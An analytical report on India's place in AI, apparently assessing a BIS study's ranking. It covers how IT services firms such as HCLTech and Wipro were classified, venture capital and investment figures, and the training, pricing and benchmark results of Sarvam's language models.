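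HCLTech (2026) announced in July that it would invest up to Rs 35 billion (about $370 million) in its own AI data centres, which may make the "cloud" label fit it a little better. Even if it spent the whole sum in one year, that would be about 2.5% of its annual revenue.

Wipro's results support the same conclusion, but in less detail. Wipro (2025) calls itself "a leading technology services and consulting company", and its IT services segment brings in nearly all its revenue. Wipro (2026) told analysts in April that the segment earned $2.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier at constant exchange rates. Wipro used to host clients' systems in its own data centres, but sold that business to Ensono, an American company, in 2018.

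### The case for the infrastructure label

Rishabh and Shreeti's choice is easier to defend than it appears from these figures. Their prompt to GPT-5 Pro lists managed computing clusters and managed networking under infrastructure, and HCLTech sells both. Its chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, told analysts in the *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the company also manages networks for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. In April it announced a contract worth more than $100 million to design, build and support an AI data centre for a large technology company. Another such contract, worth more than $180 million, followed in July. The client owns the building and the chips, but the work is part of AI infrastructure.

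The applications layer is not clearly a better fit. The prompt limits it to software and other products for end users, which describes HCLTech's software segment but not the other nine-tenths of the company. A firm that builds applications for banks and hospitals arguably belongs there anyway. The main problem is that none of the five layers is meant for companies that sell the labour of programmers and engineers, as India's largest technology companies do. A sixth layer for services would have solved this and shown India's speciality much more clearly than "cloud" does.

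HCLTech earned 55% of its revenue in the United States, 28% in Europe and only 3% in India, and some of the Indian revenue came from the local offices of foreign companies. Its market value therefore depends mainly on how much American and European companies spend on IT, and is a poor guide to the cloud services available to a hospital or start-up in India.

### The AI revenue that companies disclose

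In October 2025, HCLTech began publishing its revenue from what it calls Advanced AI, which had passed $100 million in a quarter (HCLTech, 2025). In a letter printed with HCLTech's *Message from the Chairperson*, the chief executive includes robotics, AI engineering, custom chip design and building AI data centres in the category. It excludes traditional work that employees now do with the help of AI, as well as "Classical AI", meaning older machine learning and programs that automate routine office tasks.

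| Quarter ending | Advanced AI revenue | Share of HCLTech's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about $123 million | 3.4% |
| March 2026 | $155 million | 4.2% |
| June 2026 | $171 million | 4.7% |
| September 2026 | $219 million | 5.9% |

The figure for September 2025 is calculated from the 78% yearly growth that IANS's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore* (2026) reports for the latest quarter. HCLTech often quotes a larger, "annualised" number, which is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. HCLTech (2026) gave it as $876 million in October. The total for the previous twelve months was lower because the revenue was growing quickly.

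About 6% of revenue is a small share for a company whose entire value the BIS study counts as AI. The definition behind that figure partly explains why it is low, since it excludes work that many people would call AI. But it also includes building data centres, which another company might report as infrastructure work. The accounts don't give enough detail to recalculate the share under a different definition.

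Advanced AI would also be hard to fit into one layer, because chip design belongs to compute, AI data centres to infrastructure, and industry-specific tools to applications. HCLTech relies largely on partners such as OpenAI and Google for the most advanced models, so its AI revenue gives little reason to doubt that India has hardly any value in the model layer.

TCS reports much more AI revenue, at an annualised $3.1 billion or roughly a tenth of its total, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). EconoTimes warns that the firms define AI revenue differently, so the gap between 6% and 10% may reflect what each company chose to count. In the same quarter, HCLTech's total revenue grew 2.3% quarter on quarter, TCS's grew 0.5% and Wipro's IT services revenue was flat. TCS's larger AI business therefore did not make it grow faster.

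### Moving the firms to another layer

Moving a firm from infrastructure to applications would change how India's total is divided among the layers, but not the total itself or India's seventh place. The size of the change depends on which large companies are among the 22, and the paper names only HCLTech and Wipro.

HCLTech and Wipro cannot explain India's rank by themselves. HCLTech was worth about $40 billion in the first half of 2026, and it is reasonable to assume that Wipro was worth $30 billion. India's total exceeds Britain's, which is at least $135 billion, so other Indian firms must account for at least $65 billion. The obvious candidates are TCS, Infosys and the telecoms company Bharti Airtel, each worth more than that in December 2025.

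The table works through three possible lists. TCS counts for $133 billion, Infosys for $76 billion and Airtel for $134 billion, their values in December 2025. Three further assumptions go into it:

- Airtel belongs to infrastructure.
- All the other Indian firms together are worth $20 billion, half in infrastructure and half in applications. This figure is invented, and keeps nearly all the value in infrastructure, as Business Standard reports.
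- The last column counts only 6% of each IT services firm's value, which is HCLTech's latest AI share of revenue, and counts every other firm in full.

| Large firms assumed to be on the list | India's total | Infrastructure share as classified | Infrastructure share with IT services moved to applications | India's total with 6% of IT services value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro | $299 billion | 97% | 3% | $37 billion |
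| The same four and Airtel | $433 billion | 98% | 33% | $171 billion |
| HCLTech, Wipro, Airtel | $224 billion | 96% | 64% | $158 billion |

Under the study's classification, infrastructure accounts for at least 96% of the value on all three lists. Moving the IT services firms out of infrastructure makes applications the largest layer on the first list. On the third, infrastructure remains the largest layer, but it then consists mostly of a mobile phone network. Business Standard's description of the result as "largely an artefact" would be right for the first two lists but too strong for the third.

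The last column matters more for India's rank. If the IT services firms account for nearly all the value, counting only their AI business would cut India's total by almost nine-tenths, to far below the British minimum of $135 billion. If the list includes Airtel, India would stay above that minimum, but only because Airtel, a phone company, would count in full while HCLTech would count at 6%. It would be hard to justify treating them so differently.

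The same rule would also lower the figures for Arm, Samsung and nearly every other large company in the ranking, so India wouldn't necessarily drop to eighth. Most of these companies don't publish an AI share that would allow a fair comparison.

The 6% is also rough because investors usually pay more for revenue that is growing fast, and the figure includes no such premium for AI. If they paid three times as much for each dollar of AI revenue, AI would account for about 16% of HCLTech's value. Applying that share to all four IT services firms would raise the first total from $37 billion to about $65 billion, still less than a quarter of the value that the study's method would record.

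### Falling share prices in 2026

The BIS study uses valuations from 2025, and Indian IT shares have fallen sharply since. By 8 June 2026, the Nifty IT index was down 24% since the start of the year, according to Business Today's *TCS, HCL Tech, Infosys, Wipro among top IT losers* (2026). Three weeks later, Business Today's *IT stocks set for worst performance in 18 years* (2026) reported that TCS and Infosys were trading near their lowest prices of the past year. The headline's comparison is with 2008, the year of the global financial crisis. By 1 October, the index was down 27%.

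A weaker rupee makes the loss larger in dollars, the currency of the BIS ranking. A dollar bought about 90 rupees at the end of 2025 and nearly 95 in July 2026. Shares worth $100 billion at the end of 2025 would be worth about $69 billion at the July rate after a 27% fall in rupees.

HCLTech has done better recently. Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?* (2026) gives its share price as Rs 1,432 on 4 December. Its annual profit and earnings per share imply about 2.7 billion shares, so the company was worth roughly Rs 3.9 trillion, or $41 billion at the July exchange rate. That is slightly more than its average value in the first half of the year.

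The fall in IT shares up to October lowers India's AI total on the BIS study's measure. Yet HCLTech's AI revenue in the September quarter was 78% higher than a year before, and its net profit was 21% higher. The total can therefore fall just because investors have become more worried about the future.

The large IT companies had worries besides AI. On 17 September their shares fell while the rest of the Indian market rose, and Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, Tech Mahindra, HCL Tech* (2026) linked the fall to higher interest rates in the United States, where many of their clients are. Vijayakumar also blamed HCLTech's weak start to the year on ordinary causes, such as budget cuts by two American telecoms clients.

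### Whether AI replaces the work or adds to it

Vijayakumar gave analysts an unusually specific forecast in April. He divided the IT services industry into three parts:

- About 40% of it, including application support, customer support and the traditional running of clients' infrastructure, could shrink by 3% to 5% a year for a few years.
- Another 55%, including cloud, data and security work, could use AI to grow by at least 10% a year.
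- The remaining 5% exists only because of AI. It was growing by 30% a year and could make up more than 20% of the market within five years.

These numbers are not quite consistent. If the first part shrinks by 4% a year and the others grow at the rates he gave, the newest part reaches only about 13% of the market after five years and takes about eight years to pass 20%. The same rates would make the whole industry grow by more than 5% in the first year. But HCLTech, which he expects to grow faster than the market, forecast only 1% to 4% growth for itself, and in October raised only the lower end, to 2.5%.

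Vijayakumar put the loss at 2% to 3% of revenue a year for HCLTech's mix of services. He called this "deflation", because AI lets fewer people do the same job and clients expect to pay less for it. He said a contract that used to bring in $100 million might now bring in $80 million. Rushabh Jain of Axis Capital, an investment bank, objected that even before AI, clients had been getting price cuts of 10% to 15% over the life of a renewed contract. Vijayakumar replied that the new losses came on top of those cuts, and that very little of the new losses had shown up in the company's results so far.

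Another analyst, Abhishek Pathak of the brokerage Motilal Oswal, asked whether the estimate would keep growing as models improved. Vijayakumar conceded that it might in software development. In other work he expected people to stay involved, and he said that even Anthropic's Mythos model had a very limited ability to repair live systems without human help. That was in April, and the leading models have improved since.

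HCLTech's figures allow a rough comparison of losses and gains from AI. The company reported revenue of $14.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, so the 2% to 3% loss that Vijayakumar expects would be about $300 million to $440 million a year. Its annualised Advanced AI revenue rose by about $380 million over the same twelve months. On these figures, AI adds about as much work as he expects it to take away, but the loss is a forecast and he has an incentive to keep it low.

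Investors seem unsure whether these companies belong with AI. When futures on America's technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell on 4 December, HCLTech's shares rose nearly 4%, and Business Today tagged its report "Reverse AI trade", a label for shares that people buy when they are selling AI shares. Three days earlier, the Nifty IT index had lost more than 1% while AI shares elsewhere recovered, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *IT Stock* (2026). Two days are little evidence, but if the pattern holds, India's AI total under the BIS study's method will tend to rise when investors lose faith in AI and fall when they regain it.

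## Venture capital and investment deals

Unlike HCLTech and Wipro, most young AI companies can't pay for growth out of their profits. Many depend on venture capital, the money that investors put into young, risky private firms in exchange for shares. Rishabh and Shreeti found that economies that receive more venture capital tend to have more AI producers, though the size of the economy matters much more. They also found that India is one of the few exceptions to the usual pattern of where AI firms invest.

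### What goes with having more AI firms

Rishabh and Shreeti ran two regressions, one estimating the chance that an economy has any AI producer and the other estimating how many it has. Each regression estimates how the outcome differs between economies that differ in one factor but are the same in the others. The preferred version of each covers 68 economies and uses three factors: GDP, research and development (R&D) spending as a share of GDP, and a venture capital score from 0 to 100. The score comes from the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking by the UN's intellectual property agency. The euro area counts as one economy, so at most 25 of the 68 have an AI producer.

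In the regression for the number of firms, the factors multiply:

expected number of AI firms = exp(constant + 1.282 × ln(GDP) + 0.343 × R&D share + 0.018 × venture capital score)

Doubling GDP therefore multiplies the expected number by 2^1.282, or about 2.4. Ten more points of venture capital multiply it by exp(0.18), or about 1.2. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

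| Difference between two economies | Estimate | Difference in AI firms | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the GDP | 1.282 | 2.4 times as many | 2.2 to 2.6 times |
| R&D spending higher by 1% of GDP | 0.343 | 41% more | 4% to 91% more |
| Venture capital score ten points higher | 0.018 | 20% more | 0.4% to 43% more |

The GDP estimate is precise, but the venture capital estimate is compatible with almost no difference. India's GDP is nearly twice Canada's, yet each country has 22 AI producers. If the two had equal research spending and venture capital scores, the estimates would imply roughly twice as many producers in India as in Canada. Canada spends a much larger share of its GDP on research, which would explain part of India's shortfall.

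The results for having any AI firm are weaker. GDP again has a clear link, but research spending does not. The venture capital estimate is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if there were no link, chance would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. If the estimate is correct, ten more points on the venture capital measure would raise an economy's chance of having an AI producer from 50% to about 72%.

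### Why this does not show that venture capital creates AI firms

Investors go where they expect to find good companies. If an economy already has several successful AI firms, funds will open offices there, and employees will leave those firms to start new ones that the funds can invest in. The regression would then show a positive link even if venture capital had created no firms.

Another factor, such as research spending, could also produce both the venture capital and the AI firms. In Rishabh and Shreeti's table, ten more points on the venture capital measure are associated with about 35% more AI firms when the regression includes only GDP and venture capital, but adding research spending reduces this to 20%. Adding other factors, such as immigration rules or ties to American investors, might reduce it further.

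The $500 million cut-off may create part of the link between venture capital and the number of AI firms. Private valuations mostly come from funding rounds, so a company that raised venture capital is more likely to be on the list than an equally valuable one that didn't. Countries with active venture capital markets would then appear to have more AI firms partly because more of their firms have a recorded valuation.

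The data give one set of figures per economy, all from roughly the same time, so they can't show whether the venture capital or the firms came first. A study that followed the same economies for fifteen years could at least check whether venture capital rose before the number of firms did.

A few economies also strongly influence the result. The United States and China have about three-quarters of all the AI producers, and the paper gives no estimates that exclude them. Taiwan, fourth in the world by value, is probably missing from the preferred regressions because the R&D figures come from the World Bank, which has no data on Taiwan.

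Rishabh and Shreeti describe their results as correlations, but find them "intuitive" because young AI firms need research and investors who tolerate risk. Economies with more venture capital also tend to have their AI value spread across more layers, possibly because venture capitalists will fund types of business that lenders avoid. This relationship may not be causal either.

### Bank credit

In a second pair of regressions, Rishabh and Shreeti replaced research spending with bank lending and the size of the stock market. Bank lending had no clear link with whether an economy has an AI firm, and a weak link with the number of firms. Lending higher by 10% of GDP goes with about 5% more firms, but this estimate too passes only the loosest test of statistical significance. In the same regression, ten more points of venture capital go with about 39% more firms, and that result is much firmer.

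The paper describes the link with venture capital as much larger than the link with bank credit, but the two sizes are hard to compare. One is for a change of ten points on an index and the other for a change in loans of 10% of GDP, and neither change is obviously bigger. Better evidence of a difference is that the venture capital estimate is clearly above zero, while the bank credit estimate is only barely above it.

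Banks want collateral and predictable income, and a start-up whose main assets are its software and staff has little of either. Rishabh and Shreeti note that this applies less to compute and infrastructure firms, which own machines and buildings that a bank can seize. It also doesn't apply well to the large Indian IT services firms, because their profits are steady.

### Where Indian AI firms invest

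Rishabh and Shreeti also collected the deals that AI firms made as investors from 2010 to 2025. These figures show where Indian AI firms invested, not how much investment India received. AI firms in the United States made 64% of their deals at home, and those in China made 74%. Rishabh and Shreeti count a home share of more than 30% as significant home bias. Among the economies they compare, only India, Canada and Sweden fall short of that, so the abstract is wrong to attribute home bias to "all economies" where the introduction correctly says "most economies".

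The 30% threshold is a crude test because it ignores the size of the home market. Economists usually say that investors have a home bias if they invest more at home than the home market's share of the world would suggest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI from Stanford University, 56% of the 3,499 AI companies newly funded worldwide in 2025 were American and 3% were Indian. As a rough comparison, an investor who picked among these companies at random would make about 56% of its deals in the United States, only slightly less than the American firms' 64%.

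Under the study's test, an Indian firm that made 29% of its deals in India would have no significant home bias, even though it would be choosing Indian companies about nine times as often as if it picked companies at random. This comparison is rough because it uses companies from one year and deals from sixteen. But it means that Indian firms may still prefer to invest at home, and that the finding of no significant bias mostly reflects how small the Indian market is.

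The paper doesn't explain why Indian firms invest abroad so much. AI firms in every economy except China invest heavily in American companies. Indian IT services firms have another reason to do so, because a stake in an American start-up can give them a product to install for their clients, most of whom are in the United States and Europe. The result may also depend on a few firms. India has only 22 potential investors on the list, and the percentages are based on the number of deals rather than their dollar value, so one company that bought many small stakes could outweigh the rest.

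AI firms in India, Japan and the United States make less than half of their deals in their own layer of the supply chain. In most economies, the majority of deals are within the same layer, with a share of over 90% in Sweden and between 70% and 80% in Canada and China. Rishabh and Shreeti think firms usually stay in their own layer because they know it best, even though buying into other layers could bring them skills they lack.

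India's broader range of deals may come from the way the study classifies IT services firms rather than from an attempt to diversify. In every economy, at least 44% of the deals went to companies that make applications. An applications firm that follows this pattern makes many of its deals within its own layer, while an infrastructure firm that follows it makes many outside its layer. If IT services firms made nearly all of India's deals, reclassifying them as applications firms would raise India's same-layer share to about 44% or more, and India might no longer be an exception.

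### How much money enters Indian AI

In October 2026, the Indian press reported two very different totals for private investment in AI in India. Business Standard's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026) cited a World Bank figure of $4.1 billion for 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Ten days later, Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) gave the $15 billion total in its headline without the period it covers. A Bloomberg article published in Business Standard the same day, *India's family offices bet on homegrown AI firms* (2026), gave the period as 2013 to 2025.

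Both totals come from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which uses data from Quid, a company that tracks investment. The index reports $4.09 billion for India in 2025, which matches the World Bank's figure, and $15.39 billion for the thirteen years ending in 2025. The $4.1 billion is therefore included in the $15 billion and makes up a little over a quarter of it.

The 2024 figure of $1.2 billion seems to come from the previous edition, the 2025 AI Index. Business Today's *Can India's AI dream survive a 90x funding cap with the US?* (2026) compared it with the US figure of $109.1 billion from that edition.

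| Period | India | United States | American total as a multiple of India's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.2 billion | $109.1 billion | 91 |
| 2025 | $4.1 billion | $285.9 billion | 70 |
| 2013–25 | $15.4 billion | $757.3 billion | 49 |

Figures from the same series can therefore put America's total at 49, 70 or 91 times India's. The 2025 ratio is the most useful for describing the present, and it is still about nine times the ratio of the two countries' GDPs. India's total grew faster than America's that year, but the gap in dollars widened from $108 billion to $282 billion.

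The growth from $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion is less certain than either figure, because databases add old deals when they discover them. The American total for 2024 rose by less than 1% between the two editions, but India's 2024 total is so small that one overlooked deal of $200 million would raise it by a sixth.

Quid counts the money that AI companies in a country receive, including from foreign investors, so "India invested" is also the wrong description. The series includes venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It leaves out acquisitions, share sales on the stock market, government funding and companies' spending from their own profits. HCLTech's planned data centres, for example, would not count. The AI Index therefore covers Indian start-ups and the BIS valuations cover mostly big listed companies, so the two describe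 largely separate parts of Indian AI.

Stanford HAI counts 542 newly funded AI companies in India from 2013 to 2025, almost as many as in Israel (556) or Canada (560). Each country received between $15 billion and $20 billion in funding. But Israel has nearly twice as many AI producers in the BIS study as India or Canada, so similar funding has not led to similar numbers of large firms.

### A much lower count from Tracxn

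Tracxn, an Indian company that collects data on start-ups, finds far less money. IANS's *India AI funding nearly doubles to record $1.6 billion in Jan-Sep* (2026) reports Tracxn's figures for the first nine months of each year: $616 million in 2024, $822 million in 2025 and $1.6 billion in 2026. For Tracxn's total to reach $4.1 billion in 2025, Indian AI start-ups would have had to raise four times as much in the last three months as in the first nine. Quid almost certainly counts companies or kinds of financing that Tracxn leaves out.

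The two sources also differ on when the boom came. Quid's total more than tripled in 2025, while Tracxn's rose by a third in the first nine months of that year and then nearly doubled in 2026. India's share of the world total is 1.2% in the AI Index for 2025 and 0.4% in Tracxn's figures for 2026.

Much of the problem is probably deciding what counts as an AI company. According to IANS, Tracxn recorded no stock market listings by Indian AI companies from January to September 2026. But Fractal Analytics, a Mumbai company, raised $313 million when it listed in February, and Bloomberg calls it India's first AI unicorn (a start-up worth over $1 billion) to go public. Tracxn apparently doesn't classify Fractal as an AI company.

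A few large deals account for most of the growth in 2026. The ten largest rounds brought in about 90% of the money, and the number of rounds fell from 149 to 87. Mumbai's share of the total rose from 2% to 48% in a year. Sarvam raised $345 million of the $399 million that went to start-ups building AI for Indian languages (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*).

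The difference between the number of deals and the money raised also matters for the BIS regressions, because their venture capital score appears to count deals relative to GDP, not dollars. Indian AI start-ups raised twice as much money in 2026 from far fewer deals, which would have lowered India's score despite record funding.

### Money that belongs in neither total

Business Today's *Indian billionaire family offices ramp up AI bets* (2026) puts AI investment by wealthy Indians and their family offices, which manage rich families' money, at about $760 million in 2026, nearly 50% more than before. This figure counts money from Indian investors wherever the company receiving it is based. For example, Premji Invest, the family office of Wipro's Azim Premji, owns stakes in Databricks, an American data company, and Canva, an Australian design company. Adding the $760 million to Tracxn's total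 would therefore count some deals twice and include money that left India.

American technology companies have promised the largest sums. IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) adds up $48 billion from Amazon, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Google, to be spent over several years. Only a little over $21 billion of Amazon's sum is for AI and cloud infrastructure, so the relevant total is about $54 billion. That is more than three times what private investors put into Indian AI companies from 2013 to 2025. But the American companies will own what they build, so none of this money counts as investment in an Indian AI firm.

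## Indian AI models, their test scores and their makers' valuations

Sarvam, the Bengaluru company that raised most of 2026's money for Indian-language AI, is also India's best-known developer of AI models. In June, investors valued it at $1.5 billion, three times the BIS study's cut-off. That is still less than 1% of India's AI total, whichever of the three possible lists of firms above is used, so "negligible" still fairly describes India's value in models. Sarvam's models trail American and Chinese models of similar size on general tests, and their results in Indian languages are mixed.

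### How Sarvam trained its models

Sarvam announced two language models at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It then published their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the smaller model 32 billion parameters and the larger one 106 billion. Both have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small share of the parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Sarvam 30B uses about 2.4 billion parameters per token and Sarvam 105B about 10 billion, so both need much less computation than their size suggests.

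Sarvam AI made an earlier model, Sarvam-M, by further training Mistral Small, a French model. It trained the two newer models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, from scratch. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the first stage of training used 16 trillion tokens of text for the 30B model and 12 trillion for the 105B model. The text included code, mathematics and web pages, and a substantial share was in the ten most-spoken Indian languages.

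Next, the models learned from examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, they attempted problems in mathematics, coding and web search and received rewards for correct results. Sarvam had each model make the most attempts at problems it solved only some of the time, because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves.

The Indian government provided the computing power through its IndiaAI Mission. NVIDIA puts the training cluster at more than 4,096 of its H100 chips, with the Indian data centre company Yotta as a partner. A common rule of thumb gives a rough size for the first stage of training:

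operations = 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

This comes to about 7.4 × 10²³ operations for Sarvam 105B and 2.3 × 10²³ for Sarvam 30B. A cluster of 4,096 H100s running at 30% of their top speed would need about a week for the larger model. Experiments, failed runs and the later stages add a lot to that, but it is a small job for a cluster of this size.

Sarvam 30B powers Samvaad, the company's platform for automated conversations with customers, and Sarvam 105B powers Indus, an AI assistant. In *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, Dhruvaraj (2026) reports that Sarvam's technology also provides voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, India's national identity system. SBI Life, an insurer, is introducing Samvaad for its 80 million customers.

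For uses like these, cost can matter more than skill at hard problems. Most language models break words in Indian scripts into many tokens, and each token costs money to process. Sarvam designed its models to need fewer tokens per word in all 22 of India's official languages.

### How many models come from India

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks "large-scale" models, which it defines as those that took more than 10²³ operations to train. By the estimates above, both new Sarvam models qualify, but the older Sarvam 2B does not. Outlook Business' *From Krutrim to Sarvam* gives Sarvam 2B's training text as 4 trillion tokens, which implies about half the threshold number of operations.

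India therefore has at least two large-scale models, but the threshold for "large-scale" is low by 2026 standards. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which presents Epoch AI's figures, puts the cost of reaching it at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A country could build many models that meet the threshold without coming close to the best ones.

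In this count, each model counts toward the country where its developers' employer is located, and a joint project can count toward several countries. A model that Google's engineers in Bengaluru helped build would presumably count as American, much as it would under the BIS study's headquarters rule.

Stanford's AI Index counts "notable" models instead. It takes them from another Epoch AI list, which selects models for reasons such as a record test score, historical importance or many citations. A big model that breaks no records may therefore appear in only one count. Epoch AI compiles both lists, so they are not independent checks on each other.

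*The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026), in the Indian magazine Business Today, reported that 257 AI models were on sale worldwide in August, two of them Indian. Its headline also called Indian AI the weakest. The two models are presumably Sarvam 30B and 105B. The total depends heavily on which catalogue is used and whether it includes speech models, which several Indian companies make.

"Cheapest" was a slight exaggeration. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed the French model Devstral 2 and the Canadian model North Mini Code at a price of zero, followed by Google's Gemma 3 4B. Sarvam's models had also been free in April, so at best they tied for cheapest. "Weakest" is almost certainly wrong for all 257 models, since many of those on sale are far smaller than Sarvam 105B. But both Sarvam models came last among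 the similar models that Artificial Analysis compared them with.

Sarvam has since changed its prices. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists introductory prices, valid until the end of 2026, of Rs 10 per million tokens that a customer sends, Rs 0.25 per million if the customer has sent the text before, and Rs 25 per million that the model generates. With three tokens sent for each one generated and no repeated text, the average price is about $0.15 per million. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* gives $0.04, mainly because it assumes that 70% of the tokens are repeated text.

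### Scores on general tests

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. In April it compared Sarvam's models with others that anyone can download:

| Model | Developer's country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Roughly 100 billion parameters** | | |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | United States | 22 |
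| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 |
| **Roughly 30 billion parameters** | | |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | China | 30 |
| Nemotron Cascade 2 | United States | 28 |
| Qwen3 30B | China | 22 |
| Qwen3 32B | China | 17 |
| Sarvam 30B | India | 12 |

GLM-4.7-Flash scored well above Sarvam 105B with less than a third as many parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B also scored higher, although it was released in August 2025, half a year before Sarvam announced its models. Still, Sarvam improved quickly. Its earlier model, Sarvam-M, scored only 8, even though it was built on a French model that was already trained.

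Sarvam's own results look much better. In its comparison, Sarvam 105B beats GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of 14 tests. On one of these, a set of short programming problems, it scores 71.7% to GLM's 59.5%. GLM leads only on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in existing software, where it scores 57.6% to Sarvam's 45%.

The gap is wider on Terminal-Bench Hard, one of the tests Artificial Analysis ran. It requires models to complete long tasks by typing commands into a computer. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of the tasks and GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. Both sets of results may well be accurate, because a model can be good at puzzles with a single answer and still fail at tasks with dozens of steps.

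Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 on Artificial Analysis's combined score for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through several steps. Its weakness with commands therefore doesn't extend to all agentic tasks.

Both Sarvam models also guess too much. One Artificial Analysis test adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, while declining to answer does not change the score. On a scale from −100 to 100, Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B −72. Such scores would concern a hospital or bank, because its customers may not be able to tell when an answer is made up.

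Sarvam 105B has no score on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used in November, and scores from different versions are not comparable. But the leading models of late 2026 are clearly much more capable. By July, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the models that beat Sarvam 105B in April were small, free ones. Sarvam AI's own comparisons with larger models used ones from 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The company acknowledged that other laboratories train their newest models with much larger clusters and budgets.

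### Tests in Indian languages

Sarvam trained its 105B and 30B models partly on Indian languages, and in the company's own test they usually beat other models in those languages. Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English and translated them into 22 Indian languages, using both each language's own script and the Latin letters that many Indians use in text messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers from different models. Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%.

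*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), an independent test of factual knowledge in ten languages, including English, found nearly the opposite. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is also free to download, beat Sarvam 30B in every language. Gemma's accuracy ranged from 57% to 67%, and Sarvam's from 33% to 49%, with its best score in English. Both models did worst in Tamil, where Gemma led by almost 24 percentage points.

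Gemini 3 judged fluency, use of the right script and length as well as usefulness, so an answer could win partly because it read more naturally, whereas the L3Cube test measured factual accuracy. Gemma 4 31B also costs much more to run because it uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token, about 13 times as many as Sarvam 30B. Sarvam might be a reasonable choice for a company that needs polite, fluent and cheap phone calls in Tamil, but probably not for a student with a history question.

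Sarvam-M, the older model, came first of five in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), averaging 74.4% against 72.1% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. It scored 60% on Indian cultural knowledge, while none of the others scored above 30%. The tests were probably small, which weakens this evidence. Every cultural knowledge score is a multiple of 10, which suggests about ten questions, and every score on four of the other five parts is a multiple of 20, which suggests about five questions each. If so, a single answer could have reversed the order of the top two. By comparison, the L3Cube test had about 3,450 questions in English alone.

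*IndicDBBench* (2026) provides the best independent evidence on Sarvam 105B. It tests whether a model can turn a question into a working database query. Sarvam 105B got 20% right in English and an average of 13% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. It lost 7 points, much less than the 18.6 lost by Gemma 3 27B but slightly more than two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 Mini. Training on Indian languages may have helped, but Sarvam 105B still got about a third fewer questions right when they were not in English.

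These results mostly concern the versions Sarvam released early in the year. On 22 November the company published an upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that the upgrade raised the model's average score on eight tests of conversational agents from 42.6 to 73.9, and its score for Indian languages from 30.1 to 79.1. A compressed version runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a bank could run it on its own premises.

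The upgrade is a large improvement on 30.1, the score of the model that had won 90% of comparisons in Sarvam's earlier test. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, puts the upgraded model roughly level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at a much lower price. Flash-Lite is Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, so Sarvam is still some way behind the leaders.

### Other Indian developers

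BharatGen, a publicly funded project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, makes a family of models called Param. They are hard to compare with Sarvam's models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) shows that Sarvam 30B and BharatGen's Param-1 have only one published Indian-language test in common, and that Sarvam 105B and Param-1 have none. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) provides a common set of tests that would help. Its researchers ran the tests on ten models, including both of Sarvam's, and released them for others to use.

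BharatGen also has no investors to set a price for it, so it would add nothing to India's total in the BIS study even if Param became an excellent model. The same is true of any model that a university or government laboratory builds.

Gnani.ai, another Bengaluru company, concentrates on speech. It trained Vachana, its speech-to-text model, on more than a million hours of recordings, according to Outlook Business. It also has a five-billion-parameter model that answers speech with speech, and a language model about the size of Sarvam 30B. Investors put $4.2 million into Gnani in July, Das reports. If they bought a tenth of the company, it would be worth $42 million, far below the BIS study's cut-off.

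At least one Indian model developer passed the cut-off before Sarvam. Krutrim, founded by Bhavish Aggarwal of the ride-hailing company Ola, announced in January 2024 that it had raised money at a valuation of $1 billion, so it could be one of the 22 firms. But Krutrim also sells cloud services, so Rishabh and Shreeti may have counted it under infrastructure. If they counted it under models, it would make up less than half a percent of India's total, too little to see on a bar chart.

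### Sarvam's valuation and HCLTech's stake

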